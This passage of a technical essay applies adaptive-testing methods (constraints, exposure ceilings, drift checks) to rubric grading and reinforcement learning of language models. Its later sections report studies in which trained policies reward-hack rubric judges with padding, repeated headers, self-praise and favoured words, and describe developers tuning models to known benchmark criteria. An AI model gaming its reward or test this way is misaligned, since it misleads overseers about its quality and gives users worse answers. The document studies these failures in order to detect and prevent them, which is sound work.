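Making the criterion mandatory solves this but uses one verdict per response. Another option is to weight each criterion by the harm a missed failure would do. The expected harm from leaving a criterion unchecked is the chance of failure times that harm. At quality 0, the chance of failure is 0.0025 for the aspirin criterion and 0.5 for the ordinary one, so the aspirin criterion is checked first if its failure is more than about 200 times as harmful.

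The threshold is different if the aim is to estimate the points total accurately. An unchecked criterion worth w points adds w²P(1 − P) to the variance of the total, so the aspirin criterion is checked first once it is worth about ten times as many points as the ordinary one. This calculation suits a benchmark score, while the earlier one suits a decision about whether to show an answer to a parent.

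Both calculations need a failure rate, which is hard to estimate for rare failures. The rubric generator in *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) tests draft criteria on five responses from a stronger model and three from a weaker one. When it adds criteria from its spare drafts, it skips any that all eight responses pass every time. If 5% of responses fail a criterion, all eight will pass 66% of the time, so the filter would usually discard it. Later stages generate deliberately bad answers and can restore such a criterion, but a selector that relies only on observed pass rates has no such step.

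A mandatory check also produces false alarms. If the judge wrongly fails 1% of safe answers, and only 0.25% of answers recommend aspirin, about four in five of the answers that fail will be safe. A second judge can recheck the failed answers with little extra work, since they make up only slightly more than 1% of all answers.

The failure must then affect the score. With a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 2, a response that meets five ordinary criteria has an estimated quality of 2.13. If it also fails the aspirin criterion, the estimate drops to 0.34, which is still above average. In the model, the failure is one more piece of evidence about general quality, and the five passes outweigh it.

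With a points total, a response can often fail an essential criterion and still score well. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 60 expert-written rubrics from two benchmarks of professional and computing tasks. A language model playing five expert personas decided which criteria were essential. On average, a response that failed one essential criterion and met all the others could keep up to 95% of the score. Where one failure should outweigh everything else, the scoring rule needs a gate that gives a failing response zero or caps its score at a low limit.

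### Separate scores

An evaluator can also keep a separate score for each quality, so that good coverage can't hide poor accuracy. In Shan and Shao (2026), *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, rubric feedback may be a list of scores instead of a single number. CalibratedRubric moves towards this by selecting criteria separately for different kinds of task.

Scoring each quality separately requires more verdicts for the same precision. Twelve well-matched criteria with a discrimination of 1 provide 3 units of information, which gives a standard error of 0.58. Divided evenly among three qualities, they provide 1 unit each and a standard error of 1.0. Correlations between the qualities can recover some of the lost precision. In *Methodological aspects of the highly adaptive testing design for PISA*, Fink, König and Frey (2024) propose an adaptive design for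 this international survey of 15-year-olds' skills in which a student's final reading estimate becomes the starting estimate for mathematics.

Anyone using a multidimensional model also has to distinguish the qualities a test should measure from nuisance qualities, which merely affect the answers. *Multidimensional adaptive testing with constraints on test content* covers both kinds. For rubrics, length might be a nuisance quality. An evaluator could include it in the model to account for its effect on verdicts, without choosing any criteria to measure it.

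Reinforcement learning usually needs a single reward, so someone must decide how to weigh accuracy against coverage. Keeping the scores separate until then at least makes that decision explicit. If a single scale is fitted instead, the weighting depends by default on the mix of criteria in the pool.

### Balancing content one criterion at a time

Testing organisations usually control coverage with content constraints, which specify how much of each kind of material a test must include. Han (2018), in *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing*, describes a popular method that Kingsbury and Zara proposed in 1989. Before each question, the program compares each content area's share of the questions so far with a target share. It then picks the most informative question from the area furthest below its target.

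Suppose the targets for the fever question are 50% coverage, 30% accuracy and 20% safety. The table shows which kind of criterion comes next at each stage.

| Verdicts so far | Coverage so far | Accuracy so far | Safety so far | Next criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | – | Coverage |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | Accuracy |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 0% | Safety |
| 3 | 33% | 33% | 33% | Coverage |
| 4 | 50% | 25% | 25% | Accuracy |
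| 5 | 40% | 40% | 20% | Coverage |

After six verdicts the judge has checked three coverage criteria, two accuracy criteria and one safety criterion, which is as close to the targets as six verdicts allow. Because the method works with percentages, it keeps a reasonable balance when grading can stop early.

Its main drawback for tests is that every examinee sees the content areas in the same order. Han describes a later version in which every area stays available until it reaches its maximum. That makes the order less predictable and leaves more questions to choose from, but it can postpone the least informative area to the end, so if grading stops early, the safety criterion may never be checked.

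Choosing one criterion at a time becomes harder when each criterion belongs to several categories, such as a topic, a type of check and a cost. A choice that helps meet the target for one category can make the target for another impossible to meet later.

### Assembling a full set before each choice

The *shadow test* solves this by planning ahead. In *A model for optimal constrained adaptive testing*, van der Linden and Reese have the program assemble a complete test before it chooses each question. For rubrics, the procedure would be:

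1. Start with an estimate of the response's quality.
2. Find the full-length set of criteria that has the most information at that estimate, satisfies every constraint and includes all criteria already judged.
3. Judge the most informative criterion in that set that the judge has not yet checked.
4. Return the other unjudged criteria to the pool, update the estimate and go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

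Each complete set satisfies the constraints and contains everything judged so far, so the final set must also satisfy the constraints. The examinee sees only the questions the program asks, so the rest of the test is called a "shadow".

The constraints can be detailed. Fink and colleagues' reading test has 36 questions, in 12 groups of three that each share a text or other material. Of these questions, 4 to 6 must test scanning for information, 7 to 17 must need a human marker, and nine other categories have similar limits.

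van der Linden and Veldkamp (2002), in *Constraining Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing with Shadow Tests*, write the choice as a maximisation problem with one yes-or-no variable per question. In the version for criteria, xⱼ is 1 if the set includes criterion j and 0 if not, and Iⱼ(q) is the criterion's information at the current estimate:

maximise Σ Iⱼ(q)xⱼ

subject to

- Σ xⱼ = n, the number of verdicts the evaluator can afford;
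- lower limit ≤ Σ xⱼ ≤ upper limit, summed over the criteria in each category;
- xⱼ = 1 for every mandatory criterion and every criterion already judged.

Standard optimisation software solves this problem quickly. Van der Linden and Veldkamp reported in 2002 that a personal computer took less than a second for a typical pool of test questions, and a rubric has far fewer items.

### Six criteria and four verdicts

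The fever question is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose it has the six criteria below and the evaluator can collect at most four verdicts. The aspirin check is mandatory, and at least one verdict must concern accuracy.

| Criterion | Category | a | b | Information at q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the signs that call for a doctor | Coverage | 1.6 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Covers fluids, rest and clothing | Coverage | 1.4 | 0 | 0.49 |
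| Mentions common causes | Coverage | 1.5 | −1 | 0.34 |
| Gives the correct temperature for a fever | Accuracy | 1.0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Gives the correct interval between paracetamol doses | Accuracy | 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Does not recommend aspirin | Safety | 2.0 | −3 | 0.01 |

Without constraints, the best four criteria are the first four in the table, with total information of 1.72. With the constraints, the aspirin check takes one place. Another must go to an accuracy criterion, and the best one is the temperature. The last two places go to the most informative criteria left, which are home care and the signs that call for a doctor. The total information is then 1.39.

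The constraints therefore reduce the information by 0.33 units, or 19%, and raise the standard error from 0.76 to 0.85. The accuracy rule matters even though the unconstrained set already met it. If the aspirin check were the only requirement, it would replace the temperature criterion, leaving three verdicts on coverage and none on accuracy. A fifth verdict would restore the full 1.72 units, so it may be simplest to budget for mandatory criteria separately.

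The judge first checks whether the answer lists the signs that call for a doctor. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to −1.03 (with the same prior as before). At that estimate, the criterion about common causes has information 0.56 and the one about home care has 0.30. Common causes therefore replaces home care in the new shadow set, and the judge checks it next. If the answer does list the signs, the set stays the same.

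If the answer failed the first criterion and met the second, home care would be the most informative third choice. A selector without constraints could therefore choose it, leaving only one verdict for two requirements, accuracy and aspirin.

The 19% loss is larger than the very small one Choi and van der Linden found, because a short rubric has few substitutes for a required criterion. In return, the score now reflects the answer's safety and accuracy, which the unconstrained standard error doesn't measure.

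Adding constraints can also make the problem impossible to solve. Van der Linden and Veldkamp note that in a test with a single item pool, a valid set of items exists either for every examinee or for none, and failure to find one points to a flaw in the pool. When each prompt has its own rubric, an evaluator has to check each prompt separately. If a prompt has no valid set of criteria, its rubric probably has a gap, which is better found before grading begins.

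### What training does with an unbalanced rubric

Judging every criterion doesn't guarantee balance if the rubric is unbalanced. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a policy trains on such rubrics. *Reward hacking* means raising the reward without achieving what the reward was meant to encourage.

They classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that required the judge to check whether a claim was true or whether something was absent carried 8.6%. Physicians' rubrics in HealthBench were less lopsided, at 76.1% and 22.5%. Such an imbalance is easy to create because a rubric writer can list the facts an answer should include, but not all the ways it could mislead.

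The policy was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The judge in the main medical experiment agreed with a panel of three stronger models on about 92% of verdicts. After training, the panel compared the trained policy with the original model. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging overall quality without them. The table shows how the ratings changed on a seven-point scale.

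| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The responses became much longer and contained more factual claims, including more false ones. The share of "contains" criteria they met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria they met in the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

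Those figures suggest changing the weights would not have been enough. With the actual weights, the changes add up to a gain of about 13 points. If the two groups had counted equally, the gain would still have been more than 6 points, because the existing criteria recorded only a small decline. Most of the damage the panel saw seems to have involved problems that no criterion covered.

The evidence is limited because the panel consisted of language models, each configuration was trained only once, and Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link between the rubrics' make-up and the decline as correlational. The experiment also didn't test adaptive selection, since the judge checked every criterion.

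Selection could make the imbalance worse. Responses met about half of the criteria on truth and absence, so those verdicts were not as predictable as the aspirin verdict. But meeting the "contains" criteria was associated with longer responses and more claims, while meeting the criteria on truth and absence was not. If the two groups measure different things, a single quality scale will mostly follow the larger group and assign low discriminations to the smaller one. A selector would then skip some of the few criteria that restrain the policy.

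Mahmoud and colleagues also found a lot of construct-irrelevant variance. When a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, provided the rewards, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made similar kinds of errors. They gave full credit when a criterion was only partly met, treated unstated points as stated, or accepted a mention of the right topic in place of the specific claim. Content constraints don't help with these errors, because a judge can misgrade criteria even when the set is balanced.

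### Getting the weights right

Weights determine how much each part of the construct counts, and people can set them wrongly. Aich and colleagues compared the weights in expert-written rubrics with how essential their simulated panel considered each criterion. The average correlation was only 0.195. In 10 of the 48 rubrics they could score, the correlation was negative, meaning that criteria the panel considered less essential tended to carry more weight. Some of the disagreement may come from errors by the panel, since a language model playing a cardiologist can misjudge what matters in cardiology.

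Equal weights have a more obvious weakness, which is that presentation can outweigh correctness. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of France. With equal weights, an answer that names the wrong city but has a heading and a friendly closing outscores one that just says Paris.

Yang and colleagues ask a language model which criterion in each pair matters more, presenting every pair in both orders. Each clear preference becomes a fixed ratio α, and a tie or a contradiction becomes 1. The weights are the main eigenvector of the resulting table. If the ratios are consistent, these weights fit all of them exactly. They report that this method agreed with preference labels more often than equal weights or weights a model assigned directly.

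However, a fixed ratio limits how far an essential criterion can outweigh the others. If the rubric for the French capital has one essential criterion and two equally minor ones, the weights are α : 1 : 1, and the correct answer wins only if α is greater than 2. With ten minor criteria, α would have to exceed 10. Such weights suit ordinary differences in importance, but a criterion whose failure should override everything else still needs a gate.

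Even when a rubric's weights are well chosen, an evaluator who judges only some criteria and averages their points may drop a whole category along with its weight. To keep the intended balance, the evaluator can average each category separately and weight those averages by each category's share of the full rubric. If half the points in a rubric concern accuracy and the evaluator checks one accuracy criterion and three others, the one accuracy verdict should count for half the score. The result is noisier than a simple average, but it doesn't change what is measured.

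### Criteria that nobody wrote

If the pool lacks a needed criterion, such as one about aspirin in a fever rubric, no weighting or selection rule can make up for it. Checking the criteria individually doesn't reveal such gaps. When Aich and colleagues deleted criteria from good rubrics, the average rating of how essential the remaining ones were hardly changed, because each was as good as before. An evaluator therefore needs an independent list of what the rubric should cover.

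One of their measures scores, from 0 to 1, how closely a rubric's weights match the importance of a task's objectives. A rubric can score high even if it omits an objective entirely. Suppose three objectives should have 50%, 30% and 20% of the weight, but a rubric gives them 50%, 50% and 0%. Its score by their formula is still 0.88. Checking the coverage of each objective separately is safer.

Another approach is to look for bad answers that the rubric would accept. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has one language model write a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. If a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer approves the change. In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia,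 and the original rubric checks only the name.

Across nine sets of response pairs, these rubrics identified the preferred response 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the prompt and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy was 72.8% when the model wrote responses without trying to defeat the rubric, so trying to defeat it accounts for much of the gain. The method can find only defects that its models can generate and detect.

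### When a quota doesn't fit

Content constraints can force irrelevant criteria onto a response. A rule that every selection must contain two safety criteria makes sense for medical advice, but not for a question about French irregular verbs. The verdicts on those safety criteria would be automatic passes or close to arbitrary. The evaluator would then have introduced construct-irrelevant variance while trying to prevent construct underrepresentation.

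Constraints can instead depend on the prompt. Fink and colleagues use a rule of this kind to set how many questions come from each group, which applies only if the test includes that group. For rubrics, let z be 1 if a category is relevant to the prompt and 0 otherwise. The constraint is then

Σ xⱼ ≥ lower limit × z

where the sum covers the criteria in that category. The evaluator should set z from the prompt alone. If it depended on the response, an answer could escape the accuracy criteria by making no factual claims.

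Another option is to treat constraints as preferences rather than strict rules, as the patent *Method of Item Selection for Computerized Adaptive Tests* (1995) does with content requirements. In the maximisation above, this would mean subtracting a penalty for each requirement that a set fails to meet. In the fever example, including the aspirin check lowers the total information by 0.33 units, so the check would be left out if the penalty were any smaller than that. Penalties are a sensible way to balance home care against common causes, but a poor way to protect against grave errors.

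An evaluator who only needs an average over many prompts can set the proportions for the whole collection, for example by requiring that a fifth of all verdicts concern safety. The selector can then concentrate those verdicts on the prompts where safety is relevant. A few broad safety criteria should still apply to every response, because a response to a harmless question can contain a dangerous suggestion.

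## Criteria that are applied too often

Content constraints determine which kinds of criteria a selection includes, but not how often any single criterion appears. A selector that always picks the most informative criteria will apply a few constantly and leave many others unused. A criterion's *exposure rate* is the share of examples or training steps in which the judge applies it. Testing organisations limit exposure rates because examinees learn frequently used questions. A policy can also learn to satisfy frequently applied criteria, even though it is never shown them.

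### Why a few items do most of the work

Adaptive tests usually start every examinee at the same ability estimate, so under the maximum information rule everyone gets the same first question. The second question is then one of two, depending on whether the first answer was right. *CAT-ASVAB Item Pool Development and Evaluation*, from a technical bulletin on the adaptive version of the US military's aptitude test, gives this as the reason early questions become predictable and overexposed.

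The maximum information rule also favours highly discriminating items over the rest, because information rises with the square of discrimination. Han simulated 2,000 examinees who each answered 20 questions from a pool of 400. With no limit on exposure, the rule never used more than half of the pool. *Maximum information stratification method for controlling item exposure in computerized adaptive testing* (Barrada, Mazuela and Olea, 2006) notes that the organisation has paid for questions that nobody sees, and that examinees can tell others about the ones that many people see.

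The expected number of questions shared by two randomly chosen examinees is the sum of the squared exposure rates. If a program gave each examinee 20 questions and used all 400 in its pool equally often, each question would have an exposure rate of 5%, and two examinees would share one question on average. If it used only 40 questions, each for half of the examinees, they would share ten on average.

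### The GRE in 1994

The Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which many US graduate schools require, had an early adaptive version taken on a computer. The paper test used new questions at each of its four sittings a year, but the computer test ran almost every day and reused its questions. In late 1994 Kaplan, a test preparation company, sent staff to take the computer test and memorize what questions they could. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994), 20 employees each took the test once and together recalled 70% to 80% of its questions, though later reports on the lawsuit give the number of employees as 22. Kaplan showed the results to the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran the exam, and said it had not distributed the questions.

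ETS suspended the computer test for the last week of December and promised to show each question to a smaller share of students. It also sued Kaplan. Viadero (1998) reports in *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* that Kaplan eventually paid $150,000 and agreed not to memorise and reproduce ETS questions again.

Kaplan had a commercial interest in the result, since the computer test made its large preparation classes harder to run. But FairTest's *ETS and Test Cheating*, written by a critic of ETS, cites a deposition in which ETS's president, Nancy Cole, admitted that one or two good memorisers could have given a later examinee a substantial advantage. She was also concerned by how much the Kaplan employees' tests had overlapped.

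Lower exposure rates protect best against one or two memorisers. Even if a program used all 400 questions equally often, 20 independent examinees would together see about 64% of them (1 − 0.95²⁰). To defend against an organised team, a testing organisation also has to replace its pool regularly or use several pools at once.

### Setting a ceiling

The best-known way to limit exposure is the *Sympson–Hetter method*, which James Sympson and Rebecca Hetter developed for the military test in 1985. It separates selecting an item from administering it. Suppose the ceiling is 20% and the selection rule picks a certain question for 60% of examinees. The program then administers the question only one time in three when the rule picks it, which brings its exposure rate down to 20%. The rest of the time, it sets the question aside for that examinee and considers the next most informative one. In general,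 the chance of administering a selected item is

K = r / P(S) if P(S) is greater than r, and 1 otherwise

where r is the ceiling and P(S) is the share of examinees for whom the rule selects the item.

Holding back popular questions makes the program select the next-best questions more often, and some of these may then exceed the ceiling. The organisation therefore repeatedly simulates the test and recalculates every K. For the military's paragraph comprehension test, with a ceiling of one third, the highest exposure rate was 100% in the first simulation, 54% in the second and 41% in the third. It settled at about 36%, slightly above the ceiling.

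The K values are specific to one item pool, and Han warns that changing even a single item means recalculating them. That is a problem for rubrics written for individual prompts, which are better suited to methods that adjust while the test is in use. Van der Linden and Choi's *Improving Item-Exposure Control in Adaptive Testing* refines one such method, which makes items randomly ineligible and automatically updates the probabilities to keep exposure below the ceiling. Han's own *fade-away* method divides an item's information by the ratio of its actual exposure to its target. An item with information of 0.6 that has appeared twice as often as intended is ranked as if it had 0.3.

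### Random choice and stratification

A simpler approach is to choose at random among the few most informative questions. Early versions of the military test drew the first question from the five most informative, the second from the top four, the third from the top three and the fourth from the top two. From the fifth question on, the program always used the most informative one. The random choice made the sequence harder to predict, but the test still overused its most informative questions.

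In *a-stratified multistage computerized adaptive testing* (1999), Chang and Ying instead sort the pool by discrimination and save the most discriminating questions for the end of the test. In Barrada and colleagues' simulations, for example, a pool of 250 questions is divided into five layers of 50. An examinee answers six questions from the least discriminating layer, then six from the next, and so on. Within each layer, the program picks the question whose difficulty is closest to the current estimate of the examinee's ability.

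Chang and Ying had already argued that less discriminating items can be the better choice early in a test, so stratification uses the neglected items where they work reasonably well. In real pools, though, difficulty and discrimination are often positively correlated, so a layer can run short of easy or hard items. The usual remedy is to group items by difficulty first and then spread each group across the layers. When the two properties had a correlation of 0.5, this made exposure 74% less uneven and reduced the average error from 0.302 to 0.291.

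Stratification needs a fixed test length and a large item pool. A rubric with seven criteria is too small to divide into useful layers, so random choice or a ceiling on how often each criterion is applied is more practical.

### The cost in precision

All these methods sometimes pass over the most informative item, so they usually lose some precision. On the military's arithmetic test, a ceiling of one third reduced information only slightly at every ability level, but on paragraph comprehension the loss was more noticeable around average ability. Stratification may also leave too few highly discriminating items for the end of the test (Gu, Ling and Qu, 2019, *A Modified a-Stratified Method for Computerized Adaptive Testing*).

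Strict ceilings do the most harm where there are few substitute questions. When Han applied a 20% ceiling separately within each of six ability groups, standard errors rose sharply for very strong and very weak examinees. The pool had few questions hard or easy enough for them, so the ceiling forced the program to use unsuitable ones.

Rubrics rarely have many criteria that can substitute for one another, so limiting how often each one is used can lose information. Suppose an evaluator can check two of the five relevance criteria for each document, and every document has quality 0. Compared with always choosing the two most informative criteria, applying each criterion to at most 60% of documents reduces the average information by a quarter, and using all five equally often reduces it by 45%.

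An exposure ceiling also can't be lower than the average exposure rate, which is the number of items used divided by the size of the pool. That average is 5% for a test that uses 20 of 400 questions. It is 50% when each example is graded on 15 of 30 criteria, so a 20% ceiling would be impossible.

### Evaluation with known criteria

In evaluation, the closest equivalent of Kaplan's employees is a developer who knows which criteria a benchmark uses and tunes a model to meet them. A developer can also tune to the criteria unintentionally, without reading them, by trying 50 versions of a model and keeping the one with the highest score.

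Tuning a model to meet certain criteria raises its score more when those criteria are applied more often than the rest. Suppose a model meets 60% of the criteria in each part of a pool, and its developer then tunes it to meet 90% of the criteria in one fifth of the pool. If all criteria are applied equally often, the tuning raises the score from 60% to 66%. If that fifth accounts for 80% of the verdicts, the score rises to 84%.

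The harm from overusing a criterion depends on the criterion. A multiple-choice question loses its value once examinees know the answer, but many criteria describe what a good response should contain. A model tuned to state the correct interval between paracetamol doses has learned something useful, while one tuned to meet "explains the risks clearly" may only have learned to add a heading called "Risks". The danger is greatest when a criterion is easy to satisfy superficially or is one example of a much broader requirement.

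Exposure control helps here only while some criteria remain secret. An evaluator can publish part of the pool, keep the rest private and compare scores on the two parts. If earlier models scored about the same on both and a new one scores 20 points higher on the public part, its developer has probably tuned it to the public criteria. Private criteria gradually lose their value if developers can see the verdict on each one after every run, so it is safer to report only totals. An internal evaluation that nobody is trying to improve on doesn't need any of this. Similarly, Han says that medical questionnaires don't need exposure control.

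### A reward that never changes

Keeping the criteria secret from the policy does not prevent it from learning to exploit them during training. The training algorithm reinforces whatever the judge rewards, so if one of the policy's many responses satisfies a criterion through a shortcut, the algorithm will reinforce that shortcut each time the criterion contributes to the reward. A generic criterion such as "well organised" appears in many rubrics, so a policy that starts every answer with a bulleted summary can be rewarded on all of those prompts, whatever the summary contains.

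In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on medical prompts with about 30 criteria each, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on HealthBench-Hard, which has 1,000 difficult medical prompts with physicians' criteria that the training rubrics did not include. Both the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs at least 20 times as much per token, graded the responses.

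Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. In a second experiment, which used science prompts for training and ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions, for testing, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

If the stronger judge were simply stricter, its scores would be lower throughout but would still rise with the training judge's, rather than fall as the training judge's rose. But the stronger judge's errors could have changed as the policy's style changed, and the experiment had no human ratings to rule this out. The responses themselves support Yang and colleagues' interpretation. Late in training, they consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every response to the science prompts ran to the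 length limit.

### Dropping criteria at random

Rubric dropout removes a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every training step, keeping at least three. The selection changes from step to step, so no criterion is rewarded every time. Evaluation still uses the full rubric. In Yang and colleagues' setup, one call to the judge covers all the criteria, so dropout doesn't change the number of calls.

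All the responses to a prompt must be graded on the same criteria at each step. Suppose two identical responses meet three of six equally weighted criteria, and each is graded on three criteria chosen at random. One could be graded on the three it meets and score 1, while the other is graded on the three it misses and scores 0. The algorithm would then encourage one response and discourage the other, even though they are identical. Yang and colleagues avoid this by drawing one selection of criteria, or *mask*, for the whole group of responses.

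The table gives the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600, with roughly the stated share of criteria dropped.

| Policy | Benchmark | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | HealthBench-Hard | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B | ResearchQA | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | HealthBench-Hard | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B | ResearchQA | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | HealthBench-Hard | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
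| 1.7B | ResearchQA | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The gains on ResearchQA are convincing at 8B, but those on HealthBench-Hard are small, and at 1.7B dropping half the criteria made no difference. Nearly every figure comes from a single training run. Yang and colleagues repeated only the run for the 4B medical policy with half the criteria dropped. The second run scored 23.1, about the same as no dropout, so the three-point gain in the table may be mostly luck.

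For the 8B model, the improvement was largest on criteria that require substance. By step 600, the policy met 41.9% of ResearchQA's comparison criteria when trained without dropout and 55.9% when trained with half the criteria dropped. For criteria that require examples, the figures were 59.5% and 63.4%. On the medical prompts, the share of criteria met rose from 31.3% to 44.0% for those about taking the user's context into account, but hardly changed for those about communication.

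Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. With half the criteria dropped, the 8B policy still lost 16.4 points on ResearchQA after its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The peaks were similar. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given 67.5, ten points more than the dropout run averaged late in training. A developer who can occasionally check the policy with a stronger judge should therefore use those checks to decide when to stop, whether or not the training uses dropout.

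It isn't clear exactly why dropout helps. It makes the reward less steady when it depends on a single criterion, but it does not reduce the average reward for a shortcut relative to other behaviour, because it removes useful criteria just as often. Suppose a response leads its group by four points, all from one criterion. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, the whole lead disappears in half of the steps. If the lead comes from four criteria worth one point each, the whole lead disappears in only one step out of 16. Before the algorithm rescales the rewards, both leads average two points, but the standard deviation is two points for the first and one for the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that this extra noise slows the learning of tricks that depend on one criterion, though they treat this as motivation, not an established mechanism.

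Dropping too many criteria also does harm. On the medical prompts at 8B, the score was half a point lower with 60% of the criteria dropped than with no dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that makes a response good.

### Near-duplicates

Random dropout works poorly when several criteria reward the same thing. One of the medical rubrics is for a question about the ages at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Three of its 16 criteria, though worded differently, all reward saying that the injury becomes rare after about age five. If eight criteria are dropped at random, at least one of these three remains 90% of the time, so the same statement still earns credit.

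*Block dropout* groups such criteria and keeps or drops each group as a unit, so the whole requirement disappears about half the time. Yang and colleagues form the groups in advance by comparing the criteria's wording, and split any group that grows too large. Block dropout scored higher than ordinary dropout in all six combinations of model size and subject, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain is again the least certain, because it compares the second 4B medical run of each method, and in the first runs ordinary dropout was ahead by 1.1 points.

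A ceiling on exposure has the same loophole. If three near-duplicate criteria each stay under a 40% ceiling, the requirement they share could still count in every step. The ceiling should therefore apply to the near-duplicates as a group.

### Why reweighting did worse

POW3R gives more weight to criteria that divide the group, which is roughly the opposite of what dropout does. In Yang and colleagues' medical experiment, it averaged 27.0 late in training, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training. It also had the highest share of criteria that the training judge accepted but the stronger judge rejected, at 42.2%.

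A likely reason is that a criterion looks informative while the policy is learning a shortcut to passing it. When none of the 16 responses uses the shortcut, the criterion's verdicts don't vary. Once half of them use it, the verdicts vary as much as they can, and POW3R gives the criterion extra weight at that point.

This result conflicts with the gains Tyagi and colleagues reported for POW3R. Yang and colleagues used a different version, which did not balance between categories or smooth the weights over time, and ran it only once. Tyagi and colleagues' two judges came from the same family, so a trick that fooled the first might also have fooled the second.

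Information-based selection could have the same weakness, since it also favours criteria that about half of the responses meet. Scores from the training judge can't show whether it does. Adding a ceiling on how often each criterion is applied would be a reasonable precaution. If the selector picks a criterion in 90% of steps and the ceiling is 60%, the Sympson–Hetter rule would apply it in two-thirds of the steps where it is picked, with one random draw deciding for the whole group.

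Exposure control can't protect mandatory criteria. A check for dangerous advice, for example, should never be dropped, so it is a constant target. That makes it a good place to spend money on a stronger judge.

### Criteria that become easier

Frequent use of a criterion also affects the selector's calibration. As a policy learns to meet the criterion, its responses pass more often than the earlier difficulty estimate predicts. Psychometricians call such changes *parameter drift*. In testing, drift can occur when schools start teaching a topic or when a question leaks.

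Suppose a criterion has a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0 when training begins, and its difficulty later falls to −2. For a response of quality 0, the criterion's information is now 0.10, but the old calibration still puts it at 0.56. The selector will therefore keep choosing a criterion that nearly every response passes. Each pass will also raise the estimated quality too much. With a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 2, one "met" verdict raises the estimate to 1.04 under the old calibration, but should raise it only to 0.21.

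Pass rates also rise when responses improve in general. Anchor criteria whose difficulty has stayed the same can distinguish this improvement from drift in difficulty. Yazdani and colleagues centre the quality of every response on 0 throughout training, so their method can record a general improvement as a fall in difficulty. This doesn't harm the ranking of responses within a group, but it means the estimates can't be used to track progress from month to month.

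Old calibrations may remain usable for some time. Yazdani and colleagues found that updating their predictions during training raised the correlation between predicted and actual pass rates by only 1.7 percentage points. Drift would probably matter more over longer training or for criteria that the policy has learned to exploit.

Recalibration needs verdicts that the selector did not choose, because pass rates among selected responses can be misleading. The military test collects such data by adding one unscored question to each test, as the second, third or fourth item, so that examinees don't notice it. In rubric grading, the evaluator could judge every criterion on a random 5% of prompts and refit the difficulties from those verdicts. Regrading a fixed set of old responses at the same time would show whether the judge has changed. If those responses get the same verdicts, the change in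 difficulties comes from the policy.

### Improvement or shortcut

Refitted difficulties show that a criterion has become easier for the policy, but not whether the policy has learned what the criterion was meant to teach or has learned to fool the judge.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied reward hacking by deliberately creating shortcuts. They added a bonus to the normal reward whenever a response had a certain irrelevant feature, such as praising itself or using particular words. Because they knew the score without the bonus, they could see when the policy began to exploit the bonus. They dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which two measures were both high: the gap between the scores with and without the bonus, and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature.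 Either measure alone could mislead. For example, a feature can become common because good answers tend to have it.

Exploitation appeared in six of the eight training runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It began sooner when the feature was about as common in good responses as in poor ones. In the instruction-following runs, the favoured words met that condition, and the policy was exploiting them by step 116. Self-praise was rarer in good responses, and the policy didn't exploit it until step 478. The shortcuts that policies learn first may therefore be the ones that look most like quality, which would make them harder to detect. Exploitation did harm in both cases. On a separate test of instruction following, the original model scored 31.7, the model trained without a bonus scored 33.3, and the policy that learned self-praise scored 23.7.

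In ordinary training nobody knows what score an unbiased judge would give, so a stronger judge or human graders must estimate it. When a criterion's pass rate rises sharply, they can regrade just a random sample of the responses that recently passed. Suppose the pass rate has risen from 50% to 90%. If the stronger judge's pass rate has risen from 45% to 85%, the improvement is probably real, but if it has stayed at 45%, the policy has probably learned a shortcut.

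A second check is to grade the policy on criteria that were kept out of training and that word the same requirement differently. For example, a policy that has learned when a feverish child needs a doctor should also meet a withheld criterion about which symptoms are urgent, while one that only appends a stock paragraph about seeing a doctor probably won't, provided the judge reads carefully.

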